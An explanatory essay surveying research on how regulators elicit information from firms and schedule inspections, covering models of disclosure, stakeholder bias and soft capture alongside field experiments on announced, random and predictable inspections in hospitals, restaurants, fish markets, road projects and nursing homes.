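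A regulator learns more if the firm can prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In these models, a firm with excellent test results will show them. The regulator can then assume that any firm keeping quiet has something worse, which gives a firm with fairly good results a reason to show its own, and then firms with weaker results have the same reason. This works only if the regulator knows that the results exist. When it does, asking for the data is much better than asking for the firm's opinion of it.

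A regulator may also get better answers by asking about priorities than by asking how much regulation there should be. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and does not mind which good the buyer takes, so the buyer would learn nothing from praise for both. But the seller can credibly say which is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a firm that plays down every hazard might honestly tell an inspector which of its two boilers is more dangerous, provided it does not care which one the inspector examines.

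### Advisers who disagree

Much consultation involves several parties with opposite interests, who in an extreme case can keep each other honest. Suppose two advisers know the same fact, and the regulator responds to any disagreement between them with a decision they both hate. Neither can gain by lying alone. Wolitzky presents this as an illustration more than a realistic proposal. The advisers could agree on a lie, as two members of the same trade association easily might, and an honest mistake would trigger the punishment.

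Ambec and Coria (2024), in *Environmental Regulation Informed by Biased Stakeholders*, study a more ordinary case, in which a regulator decides whether to allow or ban a product and each party recommends one or the other. The regulator should ban the product if the ratio of its expected benefit to its expected harm is below 1. Suppose that a firm, which gives harm less weight, would support a ban only if the ratio were below 0.5, and that an environmental group would support approval only if it were at least 2.

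In this model, advice that goes against an adviser's known leaning is completely reliable. If the firm recommends a ban, the ratio must be below 0.5 and a ban is certainly right, and if the environmental group recommends approval, approval is certainly right.

Usually the firm recommends approval and the environmental group recommends a ban, so the regulator learns only that the ratio is between 0.5 and 2. This is still useful, because the firm's advice alone would show only that the ratio is above 0.5. Ambec and Coria show that hearing both sides makes the regulator less likely to approve a harmful product than hearing only the firm, and less likely to ban a good one than hearing only the environmental group. When the two disagree, a third adviser with a smaller bias, such as a national authority, can break the tie even if the regulator does not know the direction of that bias.

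The bias can be large. Ambec and Coria report that in 2017 the European Chemicals Agency compared companies' assessments of the benefits and costs of continuing to use hazardous chemicals with those of technical experts. The companies put the benefits at 100 times the costs, and the experts put them at 15 times. It is hard to tell how much of the gap came from strategy and how much from a lack of skill in assessing risk.

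They also tested their predictions on 4,939 comments from 1,245 stakeholders about which substances the EU should restrict. Support for regulation strongly affected the decision when it came from firms but not when it came from environmental groups, and national authorities had more influence than other commenters. These results fit the model, but they would also fit if firms stopped resisting once they could see that a substance would be restricted anyway.

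A more serious problem is that Ambec and Coria assume all firms are biased in the same direction. Under that assumption, a single firm's support for a ban should be enough to justify it. But a company that sells a substitute would welcome a ban on a safe chemical. A regulator therefore needs to know what a firm sells before relying on a surprising recommendation from it.

### Getting a silent industry to talk

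Rivalry between firms can also be useful, because it gives some of them a reason to speak. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, treat information-gathering as a game among firms that would all prefer the regulator to stay ignorant. They leave lying aside and assume that each firm either discloses fully and truthfully or says nothing. In their first example two firms have the following payoffs, with firm A's listed first:

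| | Firm B stays silent | Firm B talks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stays silent | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| Firm A talks | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

Each firm does best if both keep quiet, but a firm that keeps quiet while its rival talks gets nothing. So firm A does better to talk if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that firm B will.

In the second example, B gets 11 instead of 8 if it talks alone, perhaps because a new rule would hurt its rival more. If both talk, A gets 4 and B gets 6. B now prefers to talk whatever A does. A can work this out, so it talks too, though both would have been better off if neither had.

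Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to look for a firm like B, and to create one if none exists. In the 1970s, American makers of aerosol products opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the propellants that damage the ozone layer. But S.C. Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. The company had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small fraction of its aerosols.

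Where no such firm exists, a regulator can reward disclosure, threaten closer investigation, or signal that a rule is coming anyway, so that firms talk in the hope of getting a milder rule. Employees may also know things their firm will not disclose. When the US Food and Drug Administration wanted to regulate tobacco, its laboratory spent weeks looking for evidence of added nicotine and found nothing useful. Industry informants were far more helpful.

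People who talk to regulators risk retaliation. A former vice president of a large retail company told Coglianese and colleagues that after the company cooperated with regulators, competitors tried to hold up some of its new construction. Regulators therefore have to promise confidentiality, and the researchers conclude that the regulatory process needs some opacity.

Keeping an informant's identity secret conflicts with the case for public comment, because the secrecy also hides what the informant asked for in return. Competitors may then have no say until a rule is in force, as in the *Mack Trucks* case. A reasonable compromise is to keep the source confidential but publish the informant's factual claim, so that others can dispute it before the agency relies on it.

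### Soft capture

Gathering information this way still takes work from the regulator. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) explains what may happen when the industry offers to do that work.

In their model, a government pays a firm for a service, such as running an electricity network, without knowing whether the firm's costs are high or low. The government has to offer enough to cover high costs, so a low-cost firm keeps the difference. It hires a regulator to study the firm's costs, because a better estimate lets it pay less. The government can see whether the regulator has submitted a study, but cannot judge how good the study is.

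Suppose the regulator's own study would cost 100 and identify the firm's cost level correctly 90% of the time, while the firm offers a free study that is right 70% of the time. The regulator can forward the firm's study, collect 100 from the government and save itself the work. The worse estimate lets a low-cost firm keep more of its hidden profit. Both the regulator and the firm gain without a bribe, threat or promise of a job, and the regulator can sincerely deny doing anyone a favour. This makes soft capture harder to detect than the tip-offs to Southwest Airlines.

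The government can do without a regulator, tolerate soft capture, or pay the regulator according to results. Paying for results gets the better study but is expensive, partly because it gives the firm a reason to offer a real bribe. Agrell and Gautier find that the government should tolerate soft capture when the firm's study is good enough to be useful and the regulator's own study would not be much better. This case resembles what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

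The firm supplies a study only because the regulator could otherwise produce a more accurate one. Without that threat it would disclose nothing, since revealing any information about its costs reduces its profit. Agrell and Gautier infer that a more expert regulator will get better information from the firm, even if the regulator never does its own study. If a government dismisses its regulator's engineers because industry supplies the analysis anyway, it should therefore expect the analysis to get worse.

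Their examples are suggestive. In 1974 OSHA relied on an estimate from industry consultants that its rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastics, would cost $1 billion. It actually cost between $228 million and $278 million. In 2001 Sweden's energy regulator, which oversaw 180 electricity distributors, endorsed a service standard written by their trade association. When parliament later pressed for independent rules, the regulator proposed rules that drew on the association's structure and compensation amounts.

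Neither case proves soft capture. Firms often find cheaper ways to comply once they have to, so a firm can honestly estimate a cost that turns out to be far too high, and the Swedish distributors may have written a sensible standard. The model also leaves out other sources of information. If an environmental group or a competitor can send the government its own study, the regulator takes a bigger risk by forwarding a poor one.

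### One inspection in eight weeks

In models of inspection, the firm's best response depends on what it knows about the date.

In a simple example, a restaurant saves 10 on cleaning in each week that it breaks a hygiene rule, and loses 100 if an inspector catches it. The inspector sees only the state of the kitchen that week. The restaurant complies whenever the chance of a visit is above one in ten, because the expected loss (the chance multiplied by 100) is then more than the 10 it would save.

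Suppose the council can carry out an average of one inspection every eight weeks. If it announces the date, the restaurant cleans up for that week and breaks the rule in the other seven, gaining 70. If the council instead inspects at random, with a 1/8 chance each week, the average number of visits is the same, but the expected penalty for breaking the rule is 12.5 in every week, so the restaurant complies in all eight.

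The draws should be independent. If the council instead picked one of the eight weeks at random and made exactly one visit, the restaurant would behave until the visit and relax afterwards, since it would know that nobody was coming back before the next cycle. On average it would comply for only four and a half weeks. With independent draws, a visit last week does not change the chance of a visit this week. The drawback is that the council will make no visit at all in about a third of eight-week periods and will visit twice or more in some others. It has to be ready to explain both to people who take them for negligence or harassment.

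### When an announcement deters

Now suppose the budget shrinks to one expected inspection in 20 weeks, or a 1/20 chance of a visit each week. The expected penalty is then only 5, so the restaurant breaks the rule all the time. Secrecy does not help, because the restaurant is right to think the risk is small.

The council can do better by announcing an eight-week period of intensive checks while hiding the dates within it. It draws lots with a 1/8 chance in each of those weeks and stays away for the other twelve:

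| Schedule, with one expected inspection in 20 weeks | Expected penalty for a violation in a checked week | Weeks of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Secret draw every week | 5 | 0 |
| One announced date | 100 | 1 |
| Announced eight-week period, secret draws within it | 12.5 | 8 |

Announcing an exact date deters the restaurant far more than necessary, because it faces an expected penalty of 100 when anything above 10 would make it comply. Announcing a period of nine weeks would still be just enough, but at ten weeks the restaurant would be indifferent between complying and not complying. The announcement is essential because, if the council concentrated its visits without saying so, the restaurant would go on assuming a risk of 1/20.

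Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, develop this logic for the police, and it also works across groups of people. In their example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain of getting caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, and 50 people commit crimes. Suppose they instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes. If each group contains 50 people and eye colour is unrelated to criminality, only the 25 crime-prone people with blue eyes commit crimes. Concentrating the checks helps because a 50% chance of getting caught deters none of the crime-prone citizens.

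Whether a crackdown helps in practice depends on how much different firms gain from breaking the rule. Suppose that half the restaurants gain only 4 a week instead of 10. Checks spread over all 20 weeks carry an expected penalty of 5, which deters that half the whole time, so restaurants comply for an average of ten weeks each. The crackdown deters every restaurant, but only for eight weeks, so spreading the checks is better. Eeckhout and colleagues show that whatever the pattern of gains, the police never need more than two levels of intensity, and sometimes one is enough.

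Two other assumptions are at least as important: the police keep their word about how intensively they will check each group, and nobody moves from a heavily checked group to a lightly checked one. People cannot easily change their eye colour, but a factory can store its waste during the announced weeks and dump it afterwards, so a crackdown would change when it pollutes but not how much. An announced crackdown is also a poor choice where one violation in an unchecked week could be a disaster. It works better for food hygiene, since a kitchen that is clean for eight weeks poisons fewer people in those weeks even if it is filthy later. Speed checks that the Belgian police announced in advance are a practical counterpart to the theory.

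### Violations that leave traces

So far the inspector has been able to see only what is happening in the week of the visit. But many violations leave evidence, such as a worn part or a false entry in a log. Suppose the inspector can find any violation since the last visit and the total penalty is still 100. A restaurant that expects an announced visit at the end of the eighth week could gain at most 80 by breaking the rule and would certainly lose 100, so it complies for all eight weeks even though it knows the date.

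Surprise is therefore most valuable where the overseen party can quickly remove the evidence, much as the government argued in *Barlow's*.

When evidence lasts, the best timing for inspections may depend on the task. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, cite a result for an inspecting body that can commit to its schedule: random inspections give the best incentives when the overseen party has to prevent a breakdown, and predictable ones do when it has to achieve a breakthrough.

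This is because of what a slacker expects to happen before the inspection. An operator who neglects a chemical plant makes an early accident more likely. The plant may not last six months, so an inspection that far off is a weak threat compared with one that could come tomorrow. A researcher who neglects a funded project makes an early success less likely, so the project will probably still be running on the review date, which makes a fixed date a strong threat.

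Most regulation is about preventing breakdowns, so this result mostly favours surprise. But it rests on the assumption that an accident, a success or a failed inspection ends the project. A restaurant that stays open after a bad rating does not fit the model well. Inspections can also be imperfect. An inspector who has just missed a hidden fault will probably miss it again the next day, which is a reason to leave some time between visits.

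### Checking to deter and checking to learn

Regulators also inspect to learn the current quality of what they oversee. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose quality rises or falls at random, though effort makes high quality more likely. Inspectors publish their findings, and the firm cares about its reputation rather than fines.

If the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. If it mainly wants information, it should inspect at regular intervals. Just after an inspection, it knows the firm's quality and would learn little from another. That knowledge goes out of date, and eventually another inspection is worth the cost.

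When both aims matter, the best policy starts with what Varas and colleagues call a "holiday", a fixed period without inspections after each inspection. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool from which it draws at random. A firm's chance of inspection does not depend on how long it has been in the pool. The length of the holiday may depend on the result of the last inspection.

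A firm keeps working during a break from inspections because quality lasts, so effort today improves its chances at the next inspection. This argument holds for training hospital staff, but hardly for a kitchen floor that someone can scrub in an evening. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as a case for random visits, and aircraft safety, where learning about a hazard early can prevent a disaster, as a case for scheduled ones.

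The policy also works only if the regulator follows it. In this model the regulator commits to its whole schedule at the start, and the authors consider only schedules that get full effort from the firm. They suspect that fines or other direct incentives would make scheduled inspections more attractive, because the regulator would then rely less on inspections to motivate the firm, but they have not proved this.

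### A regulator that may not turn up

Achim and Knoepfle drop the assumption that the regulator can bind itself, and they combine asking and inspecting in one model. A firm works to stay in compliance, sometimes falls out of it despite its best efforts, and reports to the regulator whether it is compliant. The regulator can check the report only by paying for an inspection.

The best arrangement in the model has two phases. While the firm reports compliance, it pays no fines but is inspected at regular, predictable intervals and faces the maximum penalty if it has lied. Once it admits a problem, the inspections stop and it pays a continuing fine until it complies again. It also pays a lump sum for each lapse, with a discount for reporting it early. Without the discount, the firm would be tempted to keep quiet and hope to fix the problem before the next inspection. The American aviation reporting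 programmes restrict their waivers in a comparable way.

The predictable dates give the regulator a reason to keep inspecting. If the arrangement works, the firm is telling the truth, so every inspection costs money and only confirms what the regulator already knows. A regulator with a tight budget will be tempted to skip some. But when the dates are fixed, the firm notices the first missed visit, concludes that nobody is watching and stops making an effort. If the dates were random and secret, the firm would find it hard to tell whether the regulator was making fewer visits, so it would have little reason to believe the threat of inspection in the first place.

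Relying on reports with too little checking can be dangerous. Achim and Knoepfle begin with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and once in 2019, killing 346 people in total. The Federal Aviation Administration had increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. A congressional investigation blamed the crashes largely on "grossly insufficient oversight".

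Predictable inspections are second best in this model, because a regulator that could credibly commit to random ones would get the same compliance for less money. The saving depends on how long a state of compliance tends to last. If compliance changes slowly, an occasional scheduled visit reveals a good deal about the firm's past effort. As it changes faster, the cost of enforcing the rule with scheduled visits grows without limit, while the cost of random ones falls. A regulator of restaurant kitchens, where compliance changes quickly, therefore has far more to gain from committing to random inspections than a regulator of bridges, where it changes slowly.

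Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to do so. One office could plan the inspections and another carry them out, so that the people who save money by skipping a visit don't decide whether it happens. Or the regulator could choose whom to inspect by sampling and keep public records that anyone can verify. A firm still wouldn't know when it would be inspected, but it could check afterwards that the regulator had made as many visits as it promised.

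## Experiments comparing announced, unannounced and predictable inspections

Experiments can test some of these predictions, but researchers have run few. *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) reports a search of the scientific literature that found only three articles on the difference between the two kinds of visit.

Such studies can measure three outcomes. The easiest to measure is the number of violations that inspectors find. The second is how the overseen party actually behaves on the day of the visit, which may be worse than the inspectors notice. The third is how it behaves when no inspector is there, which is usually what the public cares about most. A restaurant that scrubs its kitchen for an announced visit does better on the first two outcomes even if the kitchen is filthy again a week later.

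### Danish hospitals and Dutch nursing homes

Denmark used to require all its public hospitals to go through accreditation, in which outside surveyors check a hospital against a set of standards. The surveyors announced their visits well in advance, and critics suspected that hospitals made themselves look better than usual for them. The institute that ran the programme considered switching to surprise visits and paid for a trial to find out whether they would reveal more problems.

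For *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) invited all 30 public hospitals to take part, and 23 agreed. The researchers gave each hospital a date for a meeting between its managers and the surveyors, so every hospital expected the survey in the two days before that meeting. The surveyors kept to this schedule at 11 hospitals, chosen at random, and arrived about three months early at the other 12.

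In a study by Ehlers and colleagues, teams of one doctor and one nurse rated hospital departments on 113 indicators, which produced 16,202 usable ratings. The teams found consistent compliance in 96.0% of ratings at surprise visits and 96.5% at announced ones. After adjustment, they found 0.6 percentage points more non-compliance at the surprise visits, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points more to 1.3 points less. There was also no significant difference on the standards most critical to patient safety.

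The researchers had expected inspectors to find twice as much non-compliance at surprise visits, 10% rather than 5%. Their result makes a five-point difference unlikely but does not exclude a smaller one that would still matter. Non-compliance at the announced visits was 3.5%, so an extra 2.5 points would mean that inspectors found about 70% more at surprise visits.

The trial's 16,202 ratings also carried much less information than the same number of independent ratings would, because ratings from the same hospital tend to be alike. The researchers had assumed a correlation of 0.01 between ratings within a hospital, but it was 0.11. By the standard formula, the 700 or so ratings from a typical hospital therefore carried about as much information as nine independent ratings, rather than the 88 the researchers had expected.

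Seven hospitals declined to take part. Ehlers and colleagues think most of them declined because their next full survey was due right after the trial, and see no reason to believe their quality differed. A bigger problem is that managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare, because the researchers had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect anyone's accreditation. The researchers could not confirm rumours that some hospitals had deliberately done nothing to prepare. If managers ignored the warning, the trial could not show the effect of a warning that managers act on. Hospitals in the surprise group may also have started preparing for the survey they expected three months later, which would have made the two groups more alike.

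The standards left little room for a difference. They covered how hospitals were organised, how patients moved through treatment, and safety. Nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale, and every hospital got full marks on two of the eight critical safety standards. Some of what the surveyors checked, such as a system for following up test results, would be hard to fake at short notice. Staff can easily do other things more carefully while a surveyor is watching, such as checking a patient's identity before treatment, whether or not anyone warned them of the visit.

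The trial had little effect on Danish policy. According to *Accreditation as a management tool*, a survey of Danish hospital managers, Denmark abolished mandatory accreditation for public hospitals in 2015 after a political dispute and never introduced the revised programme that the trial was meant to inform. Australia, by contrast, ran a trial in 2017 and then required short-notice assessments, with perhaps 48 hours' warning, for all its hospitals. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the plan for a study of that policy, notes that the Danish researchers did not examine whether surprise visits change a hospital's safety culture. This gap is important because supporters of surprise visits mainly hope that hospitals will stay ready all year, and one surprise visit to a hospital that has never had one before is unlikely to create that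 habit.

The Dutch study was smaller and was not randomised. Inspectors visited nursing homes unannounced and later came back for an announced inspection. Klerks and colleagues concluded that the surprise visits gave a better picture of the care residents received but did not reveal more risks or different ones. Announced visits were better for assessing the organisation and whether it had what it needed to provide good care. Because the surprise visit always came first, a home could fix problems before the second visit, which would make announced inspections look less productive than they are. But the inspectors also knew the home by then, which would make announced inspections look more productive.

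Notice can change conduct even when announced and unannounced inspections find the same number of violations. Suppose a nursing home has ten faults, and an inspector who arrives unannounced finds six because some staff and records are unavailable. With notice, the home fixes three faults, but the manager is there with all the records, and the inspector finds five or six of the remaining seven. The two counts are nearly the same, although the home was in better condition on the announced day. This probably does not explain the Danish result, since the surveyors there reported no trouble finding people or data, but it could easily happen elsewhere.

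### Restaurants that knew the date

In 2010 the health department of the Salt Lake Valley in Utah randomly assigned 63 restaurants to announced inspections and kept another 59 on the usual unannounced ones. Inspectors visited each restaurant four times. The department tracked the five critical violations its inspectors cited most often: poor personal hygiene, wrong holding temperatures, dirty equipment, cross-contamination and the wrong concentration of sanitizer.

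Restaurants with announced inspections had significantly fewer violations for personal hygiene and dirty equipment, according to *Examination of the Association Between Announced Restaurant Inspections and Inspection Scores* (2011), a conference abstract. Their odds of a hygiene violation fell to about a ninth of the earlier level and their odds of an equipment violation to about a fifth, while the comparison group's odds did not detectably change. The abstract reports no significant improvement in the other three violations.

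One explanation is that the restaurants learned something. When a manager expects the inspector and sets aside time to talk, the inspector can explain why a rule exists, and the staff may go on following it. Another is that the owner simply cleaned the meat slicer the night before. To tell which happened, the department would have to send inspectors unannounced to both groups some weeks later. The abstract does not separate announced visits from any later surprise visits, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. A quick scrub would improve equipment cleanliness, which suggests preparation. But a restaurant can also correct its sanitizer in a minute, and sanitizer violations did not fall significantly.

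Inspectors presumably knew which restaurants were expecting them, and this may have affected what they recorded. Their judgement varied, since inspectors with standardised federal training were twice as likely as their colleagues to cite a temperature violation and about half as likely to cite dirty equipment. The analysis adjusted for that difference, but it could not adjust for inspectors being more lenient during friendly, scheduled visits.

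Two studies without random assignment suggest opposing effects of announcing inspections, and both effects may well be real. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* covers Minneapolis, where the health department scheduled restaurants for alternating announced and unannounced inspections. It reports fewer critical citations at routine inspections that followed an announced one, which suggests that restaurants learned from the announced inspection. In *Efficacy of disclosed food safety inspections in restaurants*, the two worst grades were at least twice as common at unannounced inspections as at announced ones for most items, which suggests that restaurants prepared when they had notice.

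More evidence may come from Nevada. Northern Nevada Public Health's *NNPH to launch pilot program in 2026 featuring announced annual inspections* (2025) describes a plan to announce the yearly inspections of some restaurants, pools, hotels and tattoo studios, while keeping surprise visits for complaints, suspected hazards and re-inspections. The agency hopes announced visits will make inspections less of a "gotcha" exercise and has promised to publish an evaluation. If the evaluation counts only violations at announced visits, it will be ambiguous in the same way as Utah's.

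### Hidden fish in Chile

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In 2015 the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, let researchers schedule its inspectors' visits to outdoor markets. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes the results.

The researchers randomised 106 "circuits", groups of vendors who move together between several markets over the week. Inspectors visited 83 circuits and left 23 alone. They visited 39 of the 83 on a consistent schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine, and the other 44 on days that varied from week to week. The researchers separately assigned 49 circuits to one visit a week and 34 to more frequent visits, usually two. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The inspectors did not know they were part of an experiment.

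Sernapesca never announced its dates, so this was a test of predictable inspections, not announced ones.

To measure sales, the researchers sent secret shoppers, mostly women between 40 and 50, chosen because they looked like typical customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits and asked for hake even if none was on display. The inspectors' records would have been a poor substitute because they would have missed vendors who successfully hid their fish.

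| Inspection schedule | Change in the chance that a stall would sell hake, compared with no enforcement |
|---|---|
| Predictable | −6 percentage points |
| Unpredictable | −19 percentage points |
| More than one visit a week | −7 percentage points |
| One visit a week | −16 percentage points |

The effect of predictable visits was too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between predictable and unpredictable visits was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the estimates are rough. The 19-point estimate has a standard error of about nine points.

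Vendors got around the inspections in three ways. Some moved their illegal sales. A vendor who learned that inspectors always came to the Tuesday market could sell hake at the Friday one, and some vendors closed their stalls in the market that inspectors visited. Others hid the fish, often in a cooler behind the price board. A third group put fresh hake on ice and claimed it was frozen fish caught in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many of these vendors told the secret shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell hake as frozen.

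Vendors who hide or freeze their fish can lose customers, who are attracted by displays and prefer fresh fish. A predictable schedule lets vendors hide or freeze fish only on the days they expect inspectors. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that the same vendor was less likely to hide or freeze hake, and more likely to sell it, in a market that inspectors had not visited. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of schedules, because Sernapesca chose which of a circuit's markets to visit instead of selecting them at random.

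By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in the inspected circuits were hiding or freezing it, and after four visits almost all were. In markets far from any inspections, the shoppers found no hiding or freezing after the campaign began. Enforcement as a whole reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 18 percentage points. A regulator that counted only those sales would have overstated the programme's effect, because sales of hake in any form fell by only 13 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

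Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain why more frequent visits would do worse with a model in which the vendor learns from each visit how likely the next one is and what inspectors overlook. Suppose a vendor expects an inspection on a quarter of market days. With a fine of $200, selling hake openly carries an expected fine of $50. If the chance of a visit doubles, the expected fine rises to $100. But if the vendor also learns from the extra visits that inspectors rarely open the cooler, and hiding the fish there works 70% of the time, the expected fine drops to $30. The extra inspections then make illegal sales more attractive, as long as hiding the fish costs less than $20.

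This result is less certain than the one about predictability. The gap between frequent and less frequent visits could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), and the researchers did not specify their tests of the learning theory in advance. In their model, less frequent visits deter vendors better only until vendors have learned all the tricks they can, after which more frequent visits work better again. The experiment lasted only a month, so it gives a permanent regulator little reason to cut back its inspections. A better response would be for inspectors to open the coolers and stop accepting vendors' claims about August.

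The shoppers could tell whether a stall sold hake, but not how much, and the main estimates leave out stalls that closed. Correcting for closures makes the estimated effect of enforcement larger. Vendors in inspected markets might also have pushed their suppliers to sell hake in the comparison markets, which would exaggerate the benefit. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak looked for this and found no sign of it.

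In some areas Sernapesca also sent letters, flyers and posters asking people not to buy hake in September. The campaign reduced sales in any form by about 13 percentage points. Vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide or freeze their fish, presumably because they could not sell fish they hid from customers. The government later chose to expand the campaign.

### An audit that was certain to come

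A vendor in Chile benefited from knowing the day of the inspection. In an experiment in Indonesia, the overseen party knew that an audit was coming but not when, and this knowledge benefited the public instead.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, which was more than its usual annual budget. Officials could steal some of this money by billing for materials that never arrived or for work that villagers had done unpaid. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of these projects.

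Olken's team told 283 randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly check their project, either during construction or after it. Each village heard this after settling its budget and design but before it started building. The team assigned whole subdistricts together because officials in neighbouring villages talk to one another. About two months later, a letter from the audit agency confirmed the plan, and auditors soon visited one village in each subdistrict to show that the threat was real. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, which was probably more frightening than the remote chance of prosecution.

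Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers whom the villages were not expecting dug ten holes in each finished road to see how much material was in it, while surveyors checked local prices and asked workers what they had earned. The team also built four short test roads to find out how much sand and gravel disappears when nobody steals any.

In the villages without the audit threat, 27.7% of reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit, a difference of 8.5 percentage points (p = 0.058). With smaller works such as culverts included, the figures were 29.1% and 19.9% (p = 0.034). One analysis of the road figures alone reduces the effect to 4.8 points, which is not statistically significant, but most of Olken's estimates are close to eight or nine points.

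The threat of the audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors did. When the engineers took their measurements, before the final round of audits, some villages had already been audited during construction and others had only been warned. Olken found no significant difference between them.

The announcement helped because it told officials that an audit was certain. Construction went on for months, and every truckload of gravel was a new opportunity to steal, so officials had a reason to be honest about each one. They weren't told the date, but knowing it would have made little difference because, as in the models of lasting evidence, the theft would still have been detectable in the road itself.

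The villages also knew from the letter roughly what the auditors would examine: the financial records and the physical construction. The auditors did not check who got the jobs, and in villages that expected an audit, more of the work went to relatives of project officials. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that officials replaced one kind of corruption with another, but acknowledges that they may have hired relatives they trusted to work well. Either way, it is a reason to be vague about the scope of a check even when announcing it.

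The villages in the audit group faced a much higher chance of an audit and also knew about it. The experiment did not compare announced audits with secret ones, so its result combines the effects of both changes. But, as with a crackdown, extra audits that nobody knew about would hardly have deterred anyone.

An announced audit may also lead other people to watch officials less closely. In some villages, Olken's team invited hundreds of residents to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and on average this had little effect on missing funds. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that the invitations reduced theft in villages without an audit, but not in villages that expected one.

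### An American comparison that has not appeared

None of these experiments involved large companies with a lot of money at stake. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned one that would. Its inspectors generally arrive unannounced at American drug factories but have usually given foreign ones notice, which members of Congress consider unfair to American manufacturers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, adds in *Drug Safety* (2022) that inspectors abroad may depend on the factory for a translator.

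Congress told the FDA in its 2022 spending bill to pilot unannounced inspections in India and China, and expanded the pilot the next year, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The agency planned a statistically rigorous comparison of announced and unannounced visits, according to *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet. The first phase began in India in March 2022, and GAO reports that it received an FDA evaluation of that phase dated April 2023.

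The FDA does not appear to have published the results, but in May 2025 it announced that it would build on the pilot by expanding unannounced inspections of foreign factories. Fairness to American manufacturers may justify that decision even without data on effectiveness. The results would still be valuable to other regulators, because a drug company that could lose access to the American market has a much stronger reason to prepare for an announced visit than the Danish hospitals had.

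### Sorting the results by outcome

| Experiment | Violations found | Conduct on the day of a visit | Conduct when no inspector was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | No detectable difference between surprise and announced visits | Seen only through the surveyors' ratings | Not measured |
| Dutch nursing homes (not randomised) | No more risks, or different ones, at surprise visits | Surprise visits gave a better picture of care | Not measured |
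| Salt Lake Valley restaurants | Fewer hygiene and equipment violations with notice | Probably better with notice | Unclear |
| Chilean fish markets | Not the measure used | Some vendors hid fish or closed their stalls | Unpredictable visits reduced sales more than predictable ones |
| Indonesian roads | Not compared between groups | Not measured | Less money missing when an audit was certain |

The hospital and fish-market trials measured different outcomes under different incentives, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether surprise matters. The Danish surveyors counted problems at hospitals that had no formal reason to hide them, while the Chilean shoppers observed vendors who risked two weeks' earnings and could conceal the evidence in moments. Inspections that carry penalties are usually closer to the Chilean case.

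The number of violations is the most convenient outcome to use because inspectors already record it, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Violations can fall because kitchens stay cleaner or because owners have learned where inspectors do not look. The Chilean and Indonesian researchers avoided this problem by paying people other than the inspectors to measure conduct. That is expensive, and most regulators have to rely on their own inspection records.

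## How inspected organisations behave when they can guess the date

Inspection records show how an organisation behaves during a visit, but not between visits. Some researchers have studied the time between visits using payrolls, death records and satellite images. Others have compared visits that an organisation could predict with visits it could not. Nobody randomised these inspections, so each study needs another way to isolate the effect of predictability.

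### Nursing homes between inspections

US law requires inspectors to visit every nursing home without notice at least once every 15 months. But 74% of inspections take place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one, so a home that has just been inspected can expect a long wait before the next visit. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) studies how homes respond, and shows that the time since the last visit is also a good predictor of the next one for New York restaurants, mines, public housing and drug manufacturers.

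A weekly index of effort, based mostly on payroll records of staff hours per resident, compares each home with itself at different points between inspections. Effort jumps during an inspection, then declines for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may still return to check that the home has fixed its faults, and stays low for some time. From about week 35, the chance of a new inspection climbs steeply, and effort climbs with it. In states with shorter gaps between inspections, homes increase their effort more as the next one approaches, which suggests that they are responding to the schedule.

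Outside the inspection week, effort rises modestly, by roughly 0.15 standard deviations from its low point, where a standard deviation is the home's usual variation. Residents' survival follows the same U-shape. One standard deviation of extra effort goes with 5.4% fewer deaths over four weeks, or about 2 fewer per 1,000 residents, so the 0.15 rise corresponds to less than 1% fewer deaths.

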